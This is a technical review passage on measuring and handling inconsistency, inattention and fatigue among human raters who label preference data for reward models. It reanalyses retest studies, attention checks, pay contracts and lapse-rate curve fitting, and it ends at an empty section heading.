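*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small retest. The paper's participants compared two responses to one of their own past queries, one written with access to stored details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of their pairs again, with their earlier answers hidden. The description of the retest doesn't mention swapping the sides on which the two responses appeared.

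| First answer | Same response preferred again | Self-agreement | 95% interval | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% | 0.85 |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 75% | 0.71 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% | 0.80 |

The last column is the probability p of picking the favoured response implied by each agreement figure, assuming that p is the same for every pair and that nobody called a tie on the repeat. Without lapses, probabilities of 0.85 and 0.71 correspond to reward gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9. If p varies between pairs, the column overstates its average. For example, raters who are certain about 48% of pairs and choose at random on the rest also repeat 74% of their choices, but they pick the favoured response only 74% of the time.

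How the paper counts ties may matter more than any of this. Raters preferred one response in all 75 first answers, but the scale also offered "about the same". A repeat counts as consistent only if the rater preferred the same response in both sessions. A rater who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" therefore counts as inconsistent, even though they never preferred the other response.

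The paper doesn't give the number of such cases. In the main study, 148 of the 821 usable judgements (18%) were ties. If ties were equally common on the repeats, they would account for 13 or 14 of the 24 mismatches. Without them, participants would have repeated about 83% of their choices, which implies a p of about 0.91. Ties also lower the chance level. Someone who called ties at that rate and otherwise chose at random would match their earlier preference only 41% of the time, so 58.6% would be further above chance than it looks.

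Even without this problem, 75 repeats is a small sample. The results make it unlikely that these participants would have repeated nine in ten of their choices under the paper's counting rule. "Much better" was repeated more often than "slightly better" by 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +37, so the data don't establish that it is more repeatable, though it is plausible. All these intervals treat the repeats as independent, but they came from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is larger.

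The researchers nevertheless relied on this difference when they trained their reward model only on the 291 pairs labelled "much better". They also note that the model's accuracy of 72.8% approaches the self-agreement of 73.9%. This doesn't show that the model has little left to gain, because neither self-agreement nor agreement between raters is a ceiling on accuracy. If p is 0.85 on every pair, a model that always picked the favoured response would match 85% of the labels.

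A "much better" label is also poor evidence that a pair is clear. Even with a 10% lapse rate, raters would agree with themselves on 90.5% of obvious pairs, which is above the top of the interval. Either many of the strong preferences were less settled than they looked, or raters lapsed more than 10% of the time, or ties on the repeat lowered the measured agreement.

The overall 68% isn't directly comparable with the 71.4% agreement between different experts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*. If both were measured on the same pairs, with the same rules for ties, agreement between raters couldn't really be higher than raters' agreement with themselves. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged responses to their own queries, so nobody else labelled those pairs and the variance formula can't separate their tastes from their noise.

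### Higher consistency in a similarity task

People can be much more consistent when the question depends less on what they like. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight raters to rate how similar two responses were from 1 to 5. Each rater saw three pairs again in the same session, with the order reversed and at least 12 other items in between, which gave 24 repeats for each of three questions.

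| Question | Same score on the repeat | Average change | Krippendorff's α between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.33 points | 0.373 |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 points | 0.329 |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 points | 0.606 |

Raters repeated their exact score on a five-point scale about as often as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their preferences, even though an exact match is harder to achieve than preferring the same response twice. No repeat differed from the first score by more than one point. But when two different people scored the same pair for overall similarity, 22% of their scores were more than one point apart. Raters therefore seem to have had fairly stable personal standards for similarity, which differed from person to person.

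These results don't carry over directly to preference labels, because judging how much two texts have in common doesn't require deciding which is better. Raters may also have remembered a pair after a dozen items, but they would have forgotten most of it after three days. The samples are even smaller, and the 95% interval for 16 out of 24 is 47% to 82%.

### Scores that change on the same content

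Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many human labels don't reflect a preference at all. To show this, they looked for accidental repeats in existing data. In PRISM, people talk to chatbots and score the responses, while in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is. Both use a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers converted the prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and searched for similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

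By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. These percentages mostly reflect the choice of threshold. The threshold of 15 points is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores, and if shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, 32% of them exceed one standard deviation, however large or small that deviation is.

Many of the pairs were not true repeats either. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, the person was scoring a different response and may have had good reason to score it differently. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in a way that should have changed the score. The other three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, yet the same person's two scores differed by more than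 15 points in 29.2% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Some of the published totals are hard to reconcile with other reported figures. The average difference across all 683 PRISM pairs is reportedly 23.7 points, but four fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15. For both to be true, the remaining fifth would have to differ by at least 58 points on average. The 35.7% for PluriHarms is similarly hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by type of prompt, which implies well over 240 differences above 15 points.

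A rater's scores can also change without changing their choices. If a rater in a generous mood gives every response ten extra points, their preferences between responses stay the same. Even independent errors matter mainly when the responses are close. Suppose the difference between two scores a rater gives the same response has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the errors are normally distributed. The rater would then prefer a response with a true score of 50 to one with a true score of 60 about 25% of the time, but to one with a true score of 80 only about 2% of the time. These reversals become rarer as the gap grows, much as Bradley-Terry predicts.

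The best evidence in the paper is 44 cases in which the same person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt on different occasions. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference and answers because the task requires it | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
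| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot, from whatever seems important at the time | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the person misread the response or the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference that has not yet settled | 1 | A response agreeing with a statement about leaders of insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

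The researchers picked all 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so the table can't show how often people contradict themselves on identical content, or that 57% of labels are non-attitudes. Estimating the rate of self-contradiction would require counting the identical repeats with stable scores as well. The cases also aren't fully independent, since three scores for one greeting can produce three inconsistent pairs.

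The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement of what people could plausibly care about. The researchers classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, because they thought nobody could have a 90-point preference about a reply to "Hello". That seems right, but a careless click would produce the same scores.

When raters compare two responses, a non-attitude doesn't have to depart from Bradley-Terry. A rater who doesn't care which of two greetings they receive will guess, as Bradley-Terry predicts when there is no reward gap. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A 75% of the time may have a weak preference, which developers can reasonably use in training. But they object that the usual models can't distinguish this person from one whose choice depends on wording or presentation order.

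### Inconsistency and harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency doesn't average out. They split the PluriHarms raters at the median level of inconsistency, and the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The paper's introduction describes the 13 points as the shift caused by filtering, but they are the difference between two groups of raters. If both groups are the same size and score the same number of prompts, dropping the less consistent group raises the average by half as much, or about 6.6 points.

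The link between consistency and severity may also be partly mechanical. Someone who scores nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 will rarely count as inconsistent by a 15-point standard, so they would appear both strict and reliable. The 18.6% should also be compared with the effect of removing the same number of raters at random, which would flip some close majorities too. The result shows that the choice of raters can change safety labels, but not that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

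They also argue that inattention doesn't explain all of the inconsistency, because it remains among raters who pass attention checks and give stable answers on unambiguous items, and it varies with wording and type of content. Age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency between raters, so developers can't easily screen raters for it in advance.

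This reply makes it unlikely that a few bad raters are responsible, but it doesn't rule out occasional lapses by everyone. A rater who clicks at random on one item in ten will usually pass an attention check. The variation with content also has more than one possible explanation. Of the 44 identical repeats, 26 involved small talk or plain factual questions, which a bored rater might stop reading. The reactor example is harder to interpret, because a rater might have misread the more technical version or might have judged it differently. More repeats of each item would help. If a rater gives 100, 100, 0, 100 and 100, the zero is probably a slip, whereas scores scattered across the scale suggest the rater has no settled view.

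### Raters who don't recognise their own choices

Wu tested whether people notice when someone else changes their answer. Fifty participants, recruited through the online panel Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH data. After half of the choices, Wu showed them one response alone on a new page, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify it. Four times per participant, Wu showed the response they had rejected instead.

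Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Language models, with some manual checking, then tried to match each justification to one of the two responses. Participants described the response they had originally chosen in 34.5% of the swaps and the one on the page in 21%. In 35.5%, the justification was too vague to match to either.

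Wu concludes that the task partly shapes the preferences people report. The 42 justifications that fit the substituted response give this some support, since a person with firm reasons for choosing one response would probably not invent reasons for the other. But no participant made the choice a second time, so they may have preferred the same response throughout and failed to notice that the text had changed. Of the 111 justifications that didn't object to the swap and were specific enough to trace, 62% described the participant's original choice, which suggests that the original preference often remained.

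The 91% figure also counts people who noticed and didn't object. Nine participants objected to none of their swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the pairs may also have been too close for a swap to matter much, since the participants' choices matched the existing HH labels only 56.1% of the time. The experiment is much better evidence that people don't check the record of their own choices than that their preferences are unstable. Wu leaves a proper retest to future work.

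The software recorded each participant's label before the swap, so the experiment didn't corrupt any labels. But a rater who accidentally selects the wrong response will probably not notice the lapse when a page displays the recorded choice and asks for a reason. Professional platforms often keep both responses in view, which might make such errors easier to spot. Asking the rater to choose again with the sides swapped would be a stronger check than asking them to confirm their first answer.

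## Catching inattention and fatigue while labels are collected

A rater who clicks through a batch without reading may spoil hundreds of labels before a retest repeats any pair, so developers also watch for carelessness during collection. They mix in questions whose answers they already know, and they track how fast each rater answers, whether the rater keeps choosing the response on the same side, and whether the rater agrees less with other people as the session goes on. These methods work well against raters who never read the responses, but they rarely detect occasional lapses by raters who usually do.

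### Questions with a known answer

The simplest check is a pair that looks like any other item but has one clearly better response. For example, one response might answer the question while the other discusses a different subject. A rater who always clicks at random gets half of these wrong on average. The table gives the chance that a rater passes every check when the reward gap is 5. At that gap, the error rate is 0.7% without lapses and 5.6% with a 10% lapse rate.

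| Lapse rate | 2 checks | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 97% | 94% | 87% |
| 10% | 89% | 75% | 56% | 32% |
| 30% | 71% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 100% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Five attention checks catch nearly everyone who guesses all the time, but three quarters of raters with a 10% lapse rate still pass all five. Real raters may pass even more often than the table suggests, because a response about the wrong subject is conspicuous and even someone who was skimming may notice it.

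Adding checks leads to false alarms. A developer who gives each rater 20 checks and dismisses anyone who fails one would lose 13% of the raters who never lapse. Allowing one mistake cuts that loss to under 1%. It still catches 84% of raters with a 30% lapse rate, but only 31% of those with a 10% lapse rate. A poorly chosen check can also fail attentive raters. For example, if the response marked as better is only longer, an attentive rater who likes short answers will fail.

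Factual questions about a pair can test attention without disputes over taste. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, had 12 students and researchers compare versions of a chatbot response that differed in where an advertisement appeared. Besides asking for preferences, they asked which version placed the advertisement earlier and checked the advertisement text that the rater submitted against the original sentence. Someone guessing between "A", "B" and "Tie" has a one in three chance of answering the first question correctly but almost no chance of guessing the text. But a rater can find an advertisement without reading the rest of the response, so passing both checks is weak evidence that they judged its helpfulness carefully.

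Published exclusion rates are hard to interpret. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 judgements (15.5%), but these include incomplete pairs, which may be the fault of the software. The figure also leaves out any lapses by people who passed their checks, so the true lapse rate could be higher or lower.

### Pairs of identical responses

Developers can also show the same response on both sides. If the scale includes "about the same", that is the right answer, so nobody has to decide in advance which response is better. If raters must choose A or B, there is no right answer, but their choices should split evenly between left and right. Because the responses don't differ in quality, these pairs measure how much raters favor one side.

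Qiu and colleagues included two identical pairs for each of their eight raters. The raters scored overall similarity first, then meaning and form a day later. They gave the maximum score of 5 in 46 of 48 ratings, and the other two were 4s that one rater gave to the same pair.

This is a good result, but it doesn't rule out occasional lapses. The 48 ratings come from only 32 viewings of a pair. A random click on a five-point scale misses the top score four times in five, so even if none of the 32 viewings was a lapse, the 95% upper limit on the lapse rate is about 11%. The 10% rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 therefore remains possible. Identical texts are also easy to recognise at a glance, and the same people were less consistent on ordinary repeats.

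Changing a single number in one of the two responses makes the check harder, but even an attentive rater may overlook the change. Failing such a check is therefore much weaker evidence of carelessness than failing to notice that a response is about the wrong subject.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether raters judged similarity by layout alone, which identical pairs can't reveal. They edited three pairs so that both responses had matching headings, bullet points, openings and closings but different content. Raters who looked only at the layout would have called these pairs nearly identical. The pairs' average scores for overall similarity were between 2.13 and 2.63, compared with 2.13 for ordinary pairs whose content differed to a similar degree. The layout may have had a small effect, but the raters clearly looked beyond it. A developer collecting preferences could pair a long, wrong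 response with a short, correct one to find raters who always choose the longer text.

Such thorough checking took up about a fifth of each rater's work, because eight of the 41 or 42 items each rater saw were checks or repeats.

### Speed, runs and a lean to one side

Labelling software can record behavioural signals for every label at no extra cost. The most obvious signal is how long a rater takes to choose. At 250 words a minute, reading two 200-word responses takes about a minute and a half, so a choice after five seconds is suspicious. But the responses in LLMAdBench were nearly identical apart from the position of the advertisement, so a careful rater could skim the second one. Long times can also mislead, because a rater who opens a pair and then takes a break will appear very thorough.

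Faster labelling isn't necessarily worse. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine seconds by the sixth batch. Raters sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement stayed high. Agreement fell most steeply later, after their pace had levelled off. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets they agreed on. They were probably getting faster through practice. However, tweets are so short that raters can skip little of the text, so speed may matter more when they compare long responses. It seems sensible to compare the time spent on each label with the same rater's usual time for pairs of similar length, and to treat an unusually fast label as a reason to look further.

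Long runs of the same answer are another common sign of inattention or fatigue. If the software places responses at random, a careful rater's choices of side should look like coin tosses, which produce longer runs than most people expect. Over 200 pairs, about half of careful raters will choose the same side at least eight times in a row, and 17% will do so at least ten times. Flagging only runs of 12 or more would wrongly flag fewer than 5% of careful raters.

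Counting runs catches raters who click on one side for long stretches. It doesn't catch raters who click at random, because their left and right clicks follow the same pattern as a careful rater's. A rule about long runs will also miss raters who alternate between left and right, whose choices are just as worthless.

A rater's overall share of right-hand choices has similar limits. Over 200 labels, a careful rater will usually choose the right-hand response between 43% and 57% of the time. A rater who lapses on 10% of labels, and always clicks the right-hand response during a lapse, will choose it about 55% of the time. That share is within the normal range until the rater has given nearly 400 labels. A slight preference for one side can also have causes other than carelessness.

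For a mild lean across the whole pool, it makes more sense to estimate the effect than to dismiss people. Ai and colleagues add an order term to Bradley-Terry, which multiplies the odds of choosing the first response by exp(δ). Without ties, the choice probability becomes

P(A chosen) = σ(Δ + δ),

where A is the response that appears first. A positive δ means that raters lean towards A even when the responses are equally good. Ai and colleagues also include a separate term for ties. The order term can correct for a constant lean, but not for lapses.

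Developers who use a language model to check their raters need to watch for order effects in the model's verdicts too. Ai and colleagues had eight models judge the same pairs of responses in both orders. Even the most stable model gave inconsistent verdicts 24% of the time.

### Evidence of fatigue

A developer who suspects fatigue can compare agreement early and late in the session, using pairs that several people have judged. The pairs have to appear in a random order, because if the difficult ones come last, agreement will drop even when nobody is tired.

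Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs while both have a lapse rate of 5%. If both lapse rates rise to 20%, agreement falls to 66%. Detecting this drop takes about 360 shared pairs from each part of the session, so the method suits a pool of raters better than a single person. It also fails if tired raters adopt the same shortcut, because agreement then rises.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* reports a large fall in agreement over weeks rather than hours. Three students who were native speakers of Setswana labelled tweets in seven batches of 500 between March and May. Their kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, and their raw agreement fell from about 94% to 68%. More than half of the decline in kappa came between the fourth and fifth batches, from 0.82 to 0.64. From the fifth batch onwards, two of the students also produced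 more runs of five or more identical labels. Neither tweet length nor uncertainty about the tweets' language explained the disagreements.

The run lengths are weaker evidence of fatigue than they look, because they also depend on how common each label is. In the final dataset, about 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. Independent labels in these proportions would produce runs averaging 1.6 labels. If a batch had no positive tweets and an even split between negative and neutral, the average would be 2.0 even if people worked just as carefully. A modest shift in content could therefore explain the rise to between 1.7 and 1.9.

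The fall in agreement also has several possible causes. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The paper treats this time gap as the best predictor of agreement. But a gap can't alter a label by itself, and it grew during the project, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last. The fifth batch also coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. The students may have been tired or rushed, or their standards may have drifted apart.

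The near-perfect agreement within a minute may also mean that the students sat together and talked about the tweets. The platform hid their labels from each other but couldn't have stopped a conversation. If they did confer, agreement in the early batches was artificially high, and their own judgement declined less than it appears.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that most public evidence of psychological strain among raters comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less direct evidence on preference comparisons. Public datasets also rarely record how long a rater had been working, their breaks or what they had read earlier. The paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit plan but reports no measurements of tired raters.

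Its main argument is that mood and tiredness would matter most if they usually shifted raters' preferences in the same direction, because collecting more labels doesn't remove such a shift. If the direction varies between people and over time, the effects behave like extra noise around a stable average, given enough labels. For example, if raters in the last third of every session favour the shorter response by one unit, they will choose it on 73% of evenly matched pairs in that third and 58% across the whole session. The reward model will then learn a bonus of about 0.3 for being short. This can happen even if each rater works alone. If conditions also make raters deviate together, each additional rater provides less new information.

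Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that this might arise because preference raters find some of the responses distressing, or because they are already worn down by safety work for the same company. Both explanations are plausible, but a developer can't infer the size of the effect from either. Recording the time and order of each label would at least make it possible to measure.

Some errors blamed on tiredness may come from awkward software. Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, observed people entering invalid codes in spreadsheets and constantly scrolling back to earlier labels, which risked changing one by accident. They built a tool that disables impossible labels and displays the instructions beside the conversation. Ten employees of a technology company tried both the spreadsheet and the tool. They reported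 less mental effort with the tool and took no longer. The study examined effort, speed, ease of use and preference, so it doesn't show how many wrong labels the tool prevents.

### Pay and monitoring

Reading two long responses carefully takes effort, so a rater who earns the same for guessing has a reason to guess. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study how a company could detect guessing and pay for careful work instead. They treat careless labels as coin tosses and compare two ways of checking a rater's work. In expert monitoring, the company compares the rater's labels with an expert's, and in self-consistency monitoring, it checks whether the rater answers repeated questions the same way.

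They argue that expert monitoring often works poorly for preferences because attentive people want different things. In the earlier example of firm tastes that split people 84 to 16, a rater who never lapses would agree with a careful expert from the same population 73% of the time, and a rater with a 10% lapse rate 71% of the time. Telling these two raters apart takes about 1,400 inspected labels. If they are shown the same pairs twice, the first rater never contradicts themselves, while the second does so on 9.5% of pairs. Thirty repeated pairs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the second rater contradict themselves at least once.

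Self-consistency loses much of this advantage if people waver. If everyone has the same mild preference and picks one response 84% of the time, the careful rater repeats 73% of their choices and the less careful one 69%, so telling them apart takes about 400 repeats. That is still fewer than with an expert, because a lapse on either occasion can cause a mismatch, but it is a lot of repeated work for one rater.

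Liu and colleagues then consider how to base pay on inspection results. In a binary contract, the rater gets a bonus if their score passes a threshold. In a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the score. The company does worse under either contract than it would if it could observe the rater's care directly. With n inspected labels, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for binary contracts and 1/n for linear ones, if each label is equally informative. Going from 25 to 100 inspected labels would cut the shortfall to about 42% of its previous size under a binary contract, and to 25% under a linear one.

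Earlier theory had favoured the binary contract, but it assumed workers choose from a few fixed levels of effort. Liu and colleagues let raters choose any level, so a rater can ease off slightly when they seem likely to meet the threshold. These results describe how quickly each contract improves as inspections increase, so they don't establish that a linear contract is better when a company can afford only a few inspections.

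Zhang (2025) reports a larger effect in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, but in simulated choices, with no human participants. The model describes someone who weighs the reward for being right against the effort of telling similar stimuli apart. Zhang calculated the best behaviour under that model, simulated 100 choices at each of 19 stimulus levels, and fitted a curve with a lapse rate to them. The fitted lapse rate fell from about 21% to 1% as the reward for a correct answer increased eightfold. These rates use Wichmann and Hill's scale, so they correspond to coin-toss lapse rates of about 42% and 2%.

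| Reward, in the model's units | Fitted lapse rate | Fitted sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.9% | 7.8 |
| 40 | 9.6% | 9.1 |
| 80 | 3.1% | 11.6 |
| 160 | 0.9% | 15.8 |

The simulation shows what would happen if raters traded effort against reward in this way, so it isn't evidence that an eightfold raise would remove nearly all lapses from a real project. It predicts that higher rewards should make raters better at distinguishing similar options and less likely to get the easy ones wrong. The reward in the model also depends on being correct, whereas paying more per label without inspection would mostly reward speed.

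A bonus for agreeing with other raters gives people a reason to guess what the majority will say instead of reporting their own preference. A bonus for self-consistency avoids that problem, but a rater can earn it by always picking the longer response.

### What to do with suspect labels

Dropping a whole rater works best when a few raters cause most of the lapses. If nine of ten raters lapse on 5% of labels and the other always guesses, removing the one who guesses cuts the pool's lapse rate from 14.5% to 5% and discards 10% of the data.

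Dropping individual labels is riskier because it can change which kinds of pairs remain. Careful raters often answer clear pairs quickly, so a strict minimum response time may remove many good labels on those pairs and leave a dataset with too many close ones. Dropping a label because it contradicts other raters' labels also removes honest differences of taste. It's safer to base the decision on the rater's behaviour, using rules set before anyone looks at the preferences. Some developers also use a trained model to choose which labels to remove, but this has its own problems.

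Relabelling keeps the pair in the dataset. Ai and colleagues replaced every record that failed either of their checks with one from a second round, and all the replacements passed. Ideally, a different rater gives the new label without seeing the old one, since a tired person may repeat the mistake. Even then, a passed check shows only that the rater looked at the pair.

A third option is to ask three people and use the majority label. If each label has a flip rate of ε and the flips are independent, the majority is wrong when at least two of the three are flipped:

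majority error = 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³.

With ε at 16%, a majority of three would be wrong 6.9% of the time and a majority of five 3.2%. A flip rate of 16% is high, since it is equivalent to a lapse rate of 32%, where a lapse means choosing at random. With a 10% lapse rate, ε is 5% and a majority of three is wrong only 0.7% of the time.

Shared fatigue removes part of this gain. Suppose the flip rate is 8% when raters are fresh and 24% when they are tired, and half the pairs go to three fresh raters and half to three tired ones. The average flip rate is still 16%, but the majority is now wrong on 8.2% of pairs. Developers can avoid this loss by giving each rater the pairs in a different random order, so that the same pair doesn't reach everyone at the end of a session. The flips are then independent again, and the error returns to 6.9%.

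A shortcut does more damage when all raters use it, and shuffling doesn't help. If three raters all make the same mistake on 8% of pairs, and independent flips bring each rater's total error to 16%, the majority vote is wrong on 10% of pairs. Adding more raters who use the same shortcut can't bring that below 8%.

Majority voting also distorts the labels on close pairs, even when nobody lapses. At a reward gap of 1, a Bradley-Terry rater picks the better response 73% of the time, but a majority of three picks it 82% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority labels would learn a gap of about 1.5. For training with the Bradley-Terry loss, it's better to keep all three labels as separate examples, which preserves the evidence from a 2–1 split that the responses may be close.

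## Telling lapses from the noise Bradley-Terry expects

A rater who gets clear pairs wrong may not have read the responses, or may have read them and judged badly. Careless raters need closer checking or better incentives, while raters who struggle with the material need clearer instructions, more time or easier pairs. Counting errors on one kind of pair can't distinguish these causes, so researchers look at how the error rate changes with the reward gap.

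### The shape of the choice curve

Psychologists plot choice probability against the strength of a stimulus. With preference labels, the reward gap Δ takes the place of stimulus strength. A curve that allows for the main departures from Bradley-Terry is

P(A chosen) = (1 − λ) σ(βΔ + η) + λ/2,

where A is the response on the right of the screen, λ is the lapse rate, β is the rater's sensitivity to the gap (unrelated to the β in DPO) and η is a preference for the right-hand side. Plain Bradley-Terry has λ = 0, β = 1 and η = 0.

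Lapses lower the ceiling of the curve from 1 to 1 − λ/2 and raise its floor from 0 to λ/2. Low sensitivity flattens the slope, but the curve still approaches 1 on clear enough pairs. A side preference shifts the whole curve, so that raters split evenly at a gap of −η/β instead of zero.

Hidden differences lower β for only some pairs, but averaged over many pairs they can look just like lapses. If one clear pair in ten has a completely hidden difference, raters who never lapse get 94.4% of pairs at a gap of 5 right, the same as with a 10% lapse rate. But hidden differences concentrate errors on the same few pairs for every rater, while lapses scatter them over all the pairs, so several labels per pair are enough to tell the two apart.

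Low sensitivity is also easy to confuse with lapses. The table compares a rater who has normal sensitivity and a 10% lapse rate to one who has a slope of 0.8 and never lapses. The last column gives the number of labels needed to reject the slope of 0.8 with 80% power at the 5% level, if the labels come from the first rater.

| Reward gap | Correct with 10% lapses, slope 1 | Correct with no lapses, slope 0.8 | Labels needed |
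|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 69.0% | about 5,100 |
| 2 | 84.3% | 83.2% | about 9,400 |
| 5 | 94.4% | 98.2% | about 140 |

Only clear pairs can distinguish low sensitivity from lapses with a reasonable number of labels. In 140 labels at a gap of 5, the rater with low sensitivity (a slope of 0.8 and no lapses) makes 2.5 errors on average, and the rater with a 10% lapse rate makes 7.8. A developer who suspects lapses after six or more errors will wrongly suspect the first rater about 4% of the time and correctly suspect the second 80% of the time.

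This calculation assumes a slope of 0.8. A slope of 0.56 would also produce 94.4% correct choices at a gap of 5, so the clear pairs alone can't rule out very low sensitivity. But that slope predicts only 75.6% at a gap of 2, where the rater who lapses gets 84.3%, and about 175 labels at that gap are enough to distinguish the two. A good test therefore needs mostly clear pairs, plus some of moderate difficulty to estimate the slope.

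### Measuring the gap separately

The gaps must come from a source other than the labels being tested. Suppose a developer trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on labels with a 10% lapse rate and calculates the gaps from its scores. On a pair with a true gap of 5, raters choose the better response 94.4% of the time, so a model that fits the pair exactly will give it a gap of 2.8. Bradley-Terry predicts 94.4% correct choices at that gap, so comparing the labels with its prediction won't reveal the lapses.

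Pairs with a known answer avoid this problem, but they usually show only that the gap is large. Choices from a separate group of raters can be used to estimate mid-sized gaps. If 50 people judge a pair and 44 prefer A, the log-odds give a gap of 2.0, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 2.8. But these raters also lapse. If they do so 10% of the time, the gap estimated from their choices can't exceed 2.9 however clear the pair is, so this method is better for ordering pairs than for measuring the largest gaps.

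Researchers can also damage a good response by controlled amounts, for example by inserting one, two or four factual errors, and pair each version with the original. If each error lowers the response's value by roughly the same amount, they don't need to know that amount in log-odds beforehand, because the fitted slope estimates it. The errors should be easy to notice. Otherwise researchers will mistake raters' failure to spot them for low sensitivity or lapses.

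More damage also shows whether the error rate levels off. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* warns that errors on a test's easiest items may come from low sensitivity, too narrow a range of items or changes in how the subject weighs the evidence. Raising the gap from 5 to 8 would cut the error rate from 1.8% to 0.2% for the rater with a slope of 0.8, but only from 5.6% to 5.0% for the one with a 10% lapse rate.

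### Fitting the curve

Given the gaps, researchers fit λ, β and η by maximum likelihood. Developers fit reward models the same way, but with billions of unknowns instead of three. Researchers must randomize which response appears on which side, or a side preference will be mixed up with quality. If lapsing raters tend to click on one side, fitting separate lapse rates for left and right helps because it lets the floor and the ceiling move by different amounts.

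The software needs an upper limit on the lapse rate, and the choice can affect the estimate. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* allows up to 10% wrong answers at the top of the curve, which corresponds to coin-toss lapses on 20% of trials. This limit is higher than the 6% Wichmann and Hill suggested, because older people and neurological patients may be less attentive. *Sensory processing in humans and mice fluctuates between external and internal modes* allows up to 50%. A high limit makes sense for raters, since some may click through everything. If the best estimate equals the limit, the limit determined the estimate, and the researchers should raise the limit.

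An estimate of λ also needs a confidence interval. A common method is to simulate about 1,000 datasets from the fitted curve, refit the curve to each, and report the range of the middle 95% of the estimates. When many raters contribute labels, a safer method is to resample raters, keeping each rater's labels together, because labels from one person aren't independent.

The intervals can be wide. Suppose the true lapse rate λ is 10%, the slope is 1 and there is no side preference. With 600 labels divided equally between gaps of 1, 2 and 5, the 95% margin of error on λ is about seven percentage points. If 400 of the 600 labels are at a gap of 5 and 200 at a gap of 2, the margin falls to about 5.5 points.

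A few known-answer pairs are far less informative. In *Psychophysics with children*, participants completed 16 catch trials, which are easy items that test attention. Most made no errors. One error corresponds to an estimated lapse rate of 12.5%, because a guess is right half the time, but an exact 95% interval runs from below 1% to about 60%. Even a perfect score is compatible with a lapse rate of 34%.

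Some researchers keep λ in the model only if it improves the fit enough to justify an extra parameter. Under the Akaike information criterion, λ must raise the log-likelihood by more than 1. The Bayesian information criterion is stricter and requires more than 3.2 with 600 labels. When there are few clear pairs, λ can fail either test even if the rater's lapse rate is substantial, so its interval is worth reporting whether or not λ stays in the model.

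Fixing λ at zero distorts the slope, as in Wichmann and Hill's example of the observer who blinked. If the rater with a 10% lapse rate gives equal numbers of labels at gaps of 1, 2 and 5, the best fit without lapses has a slope of 0.69 instead of 1. It predicts 66.6%, 80.0% and 97.0% correct, but the true rates are 70.8%, 84.3% and 94.4%. The fitted curve overstates the errors on close pairs and understates them on clear ones. A developer would mistake the rater's inattention for poor judgement.

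How much harm lapses do depends on what researchers want to estimate. *Psychophysics with children* simulated lapses to test their effect on estimates of a threshold, the stimulus strength at which someone reaches a chosen accuracy. Fitting a curve gave less biased thresholds than two common adaptive methods, even with the lapse rate fixed at zero. Slopes and error rates on clear pairs depend more directly on the lapse term.

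### Other causes of a low ceiling

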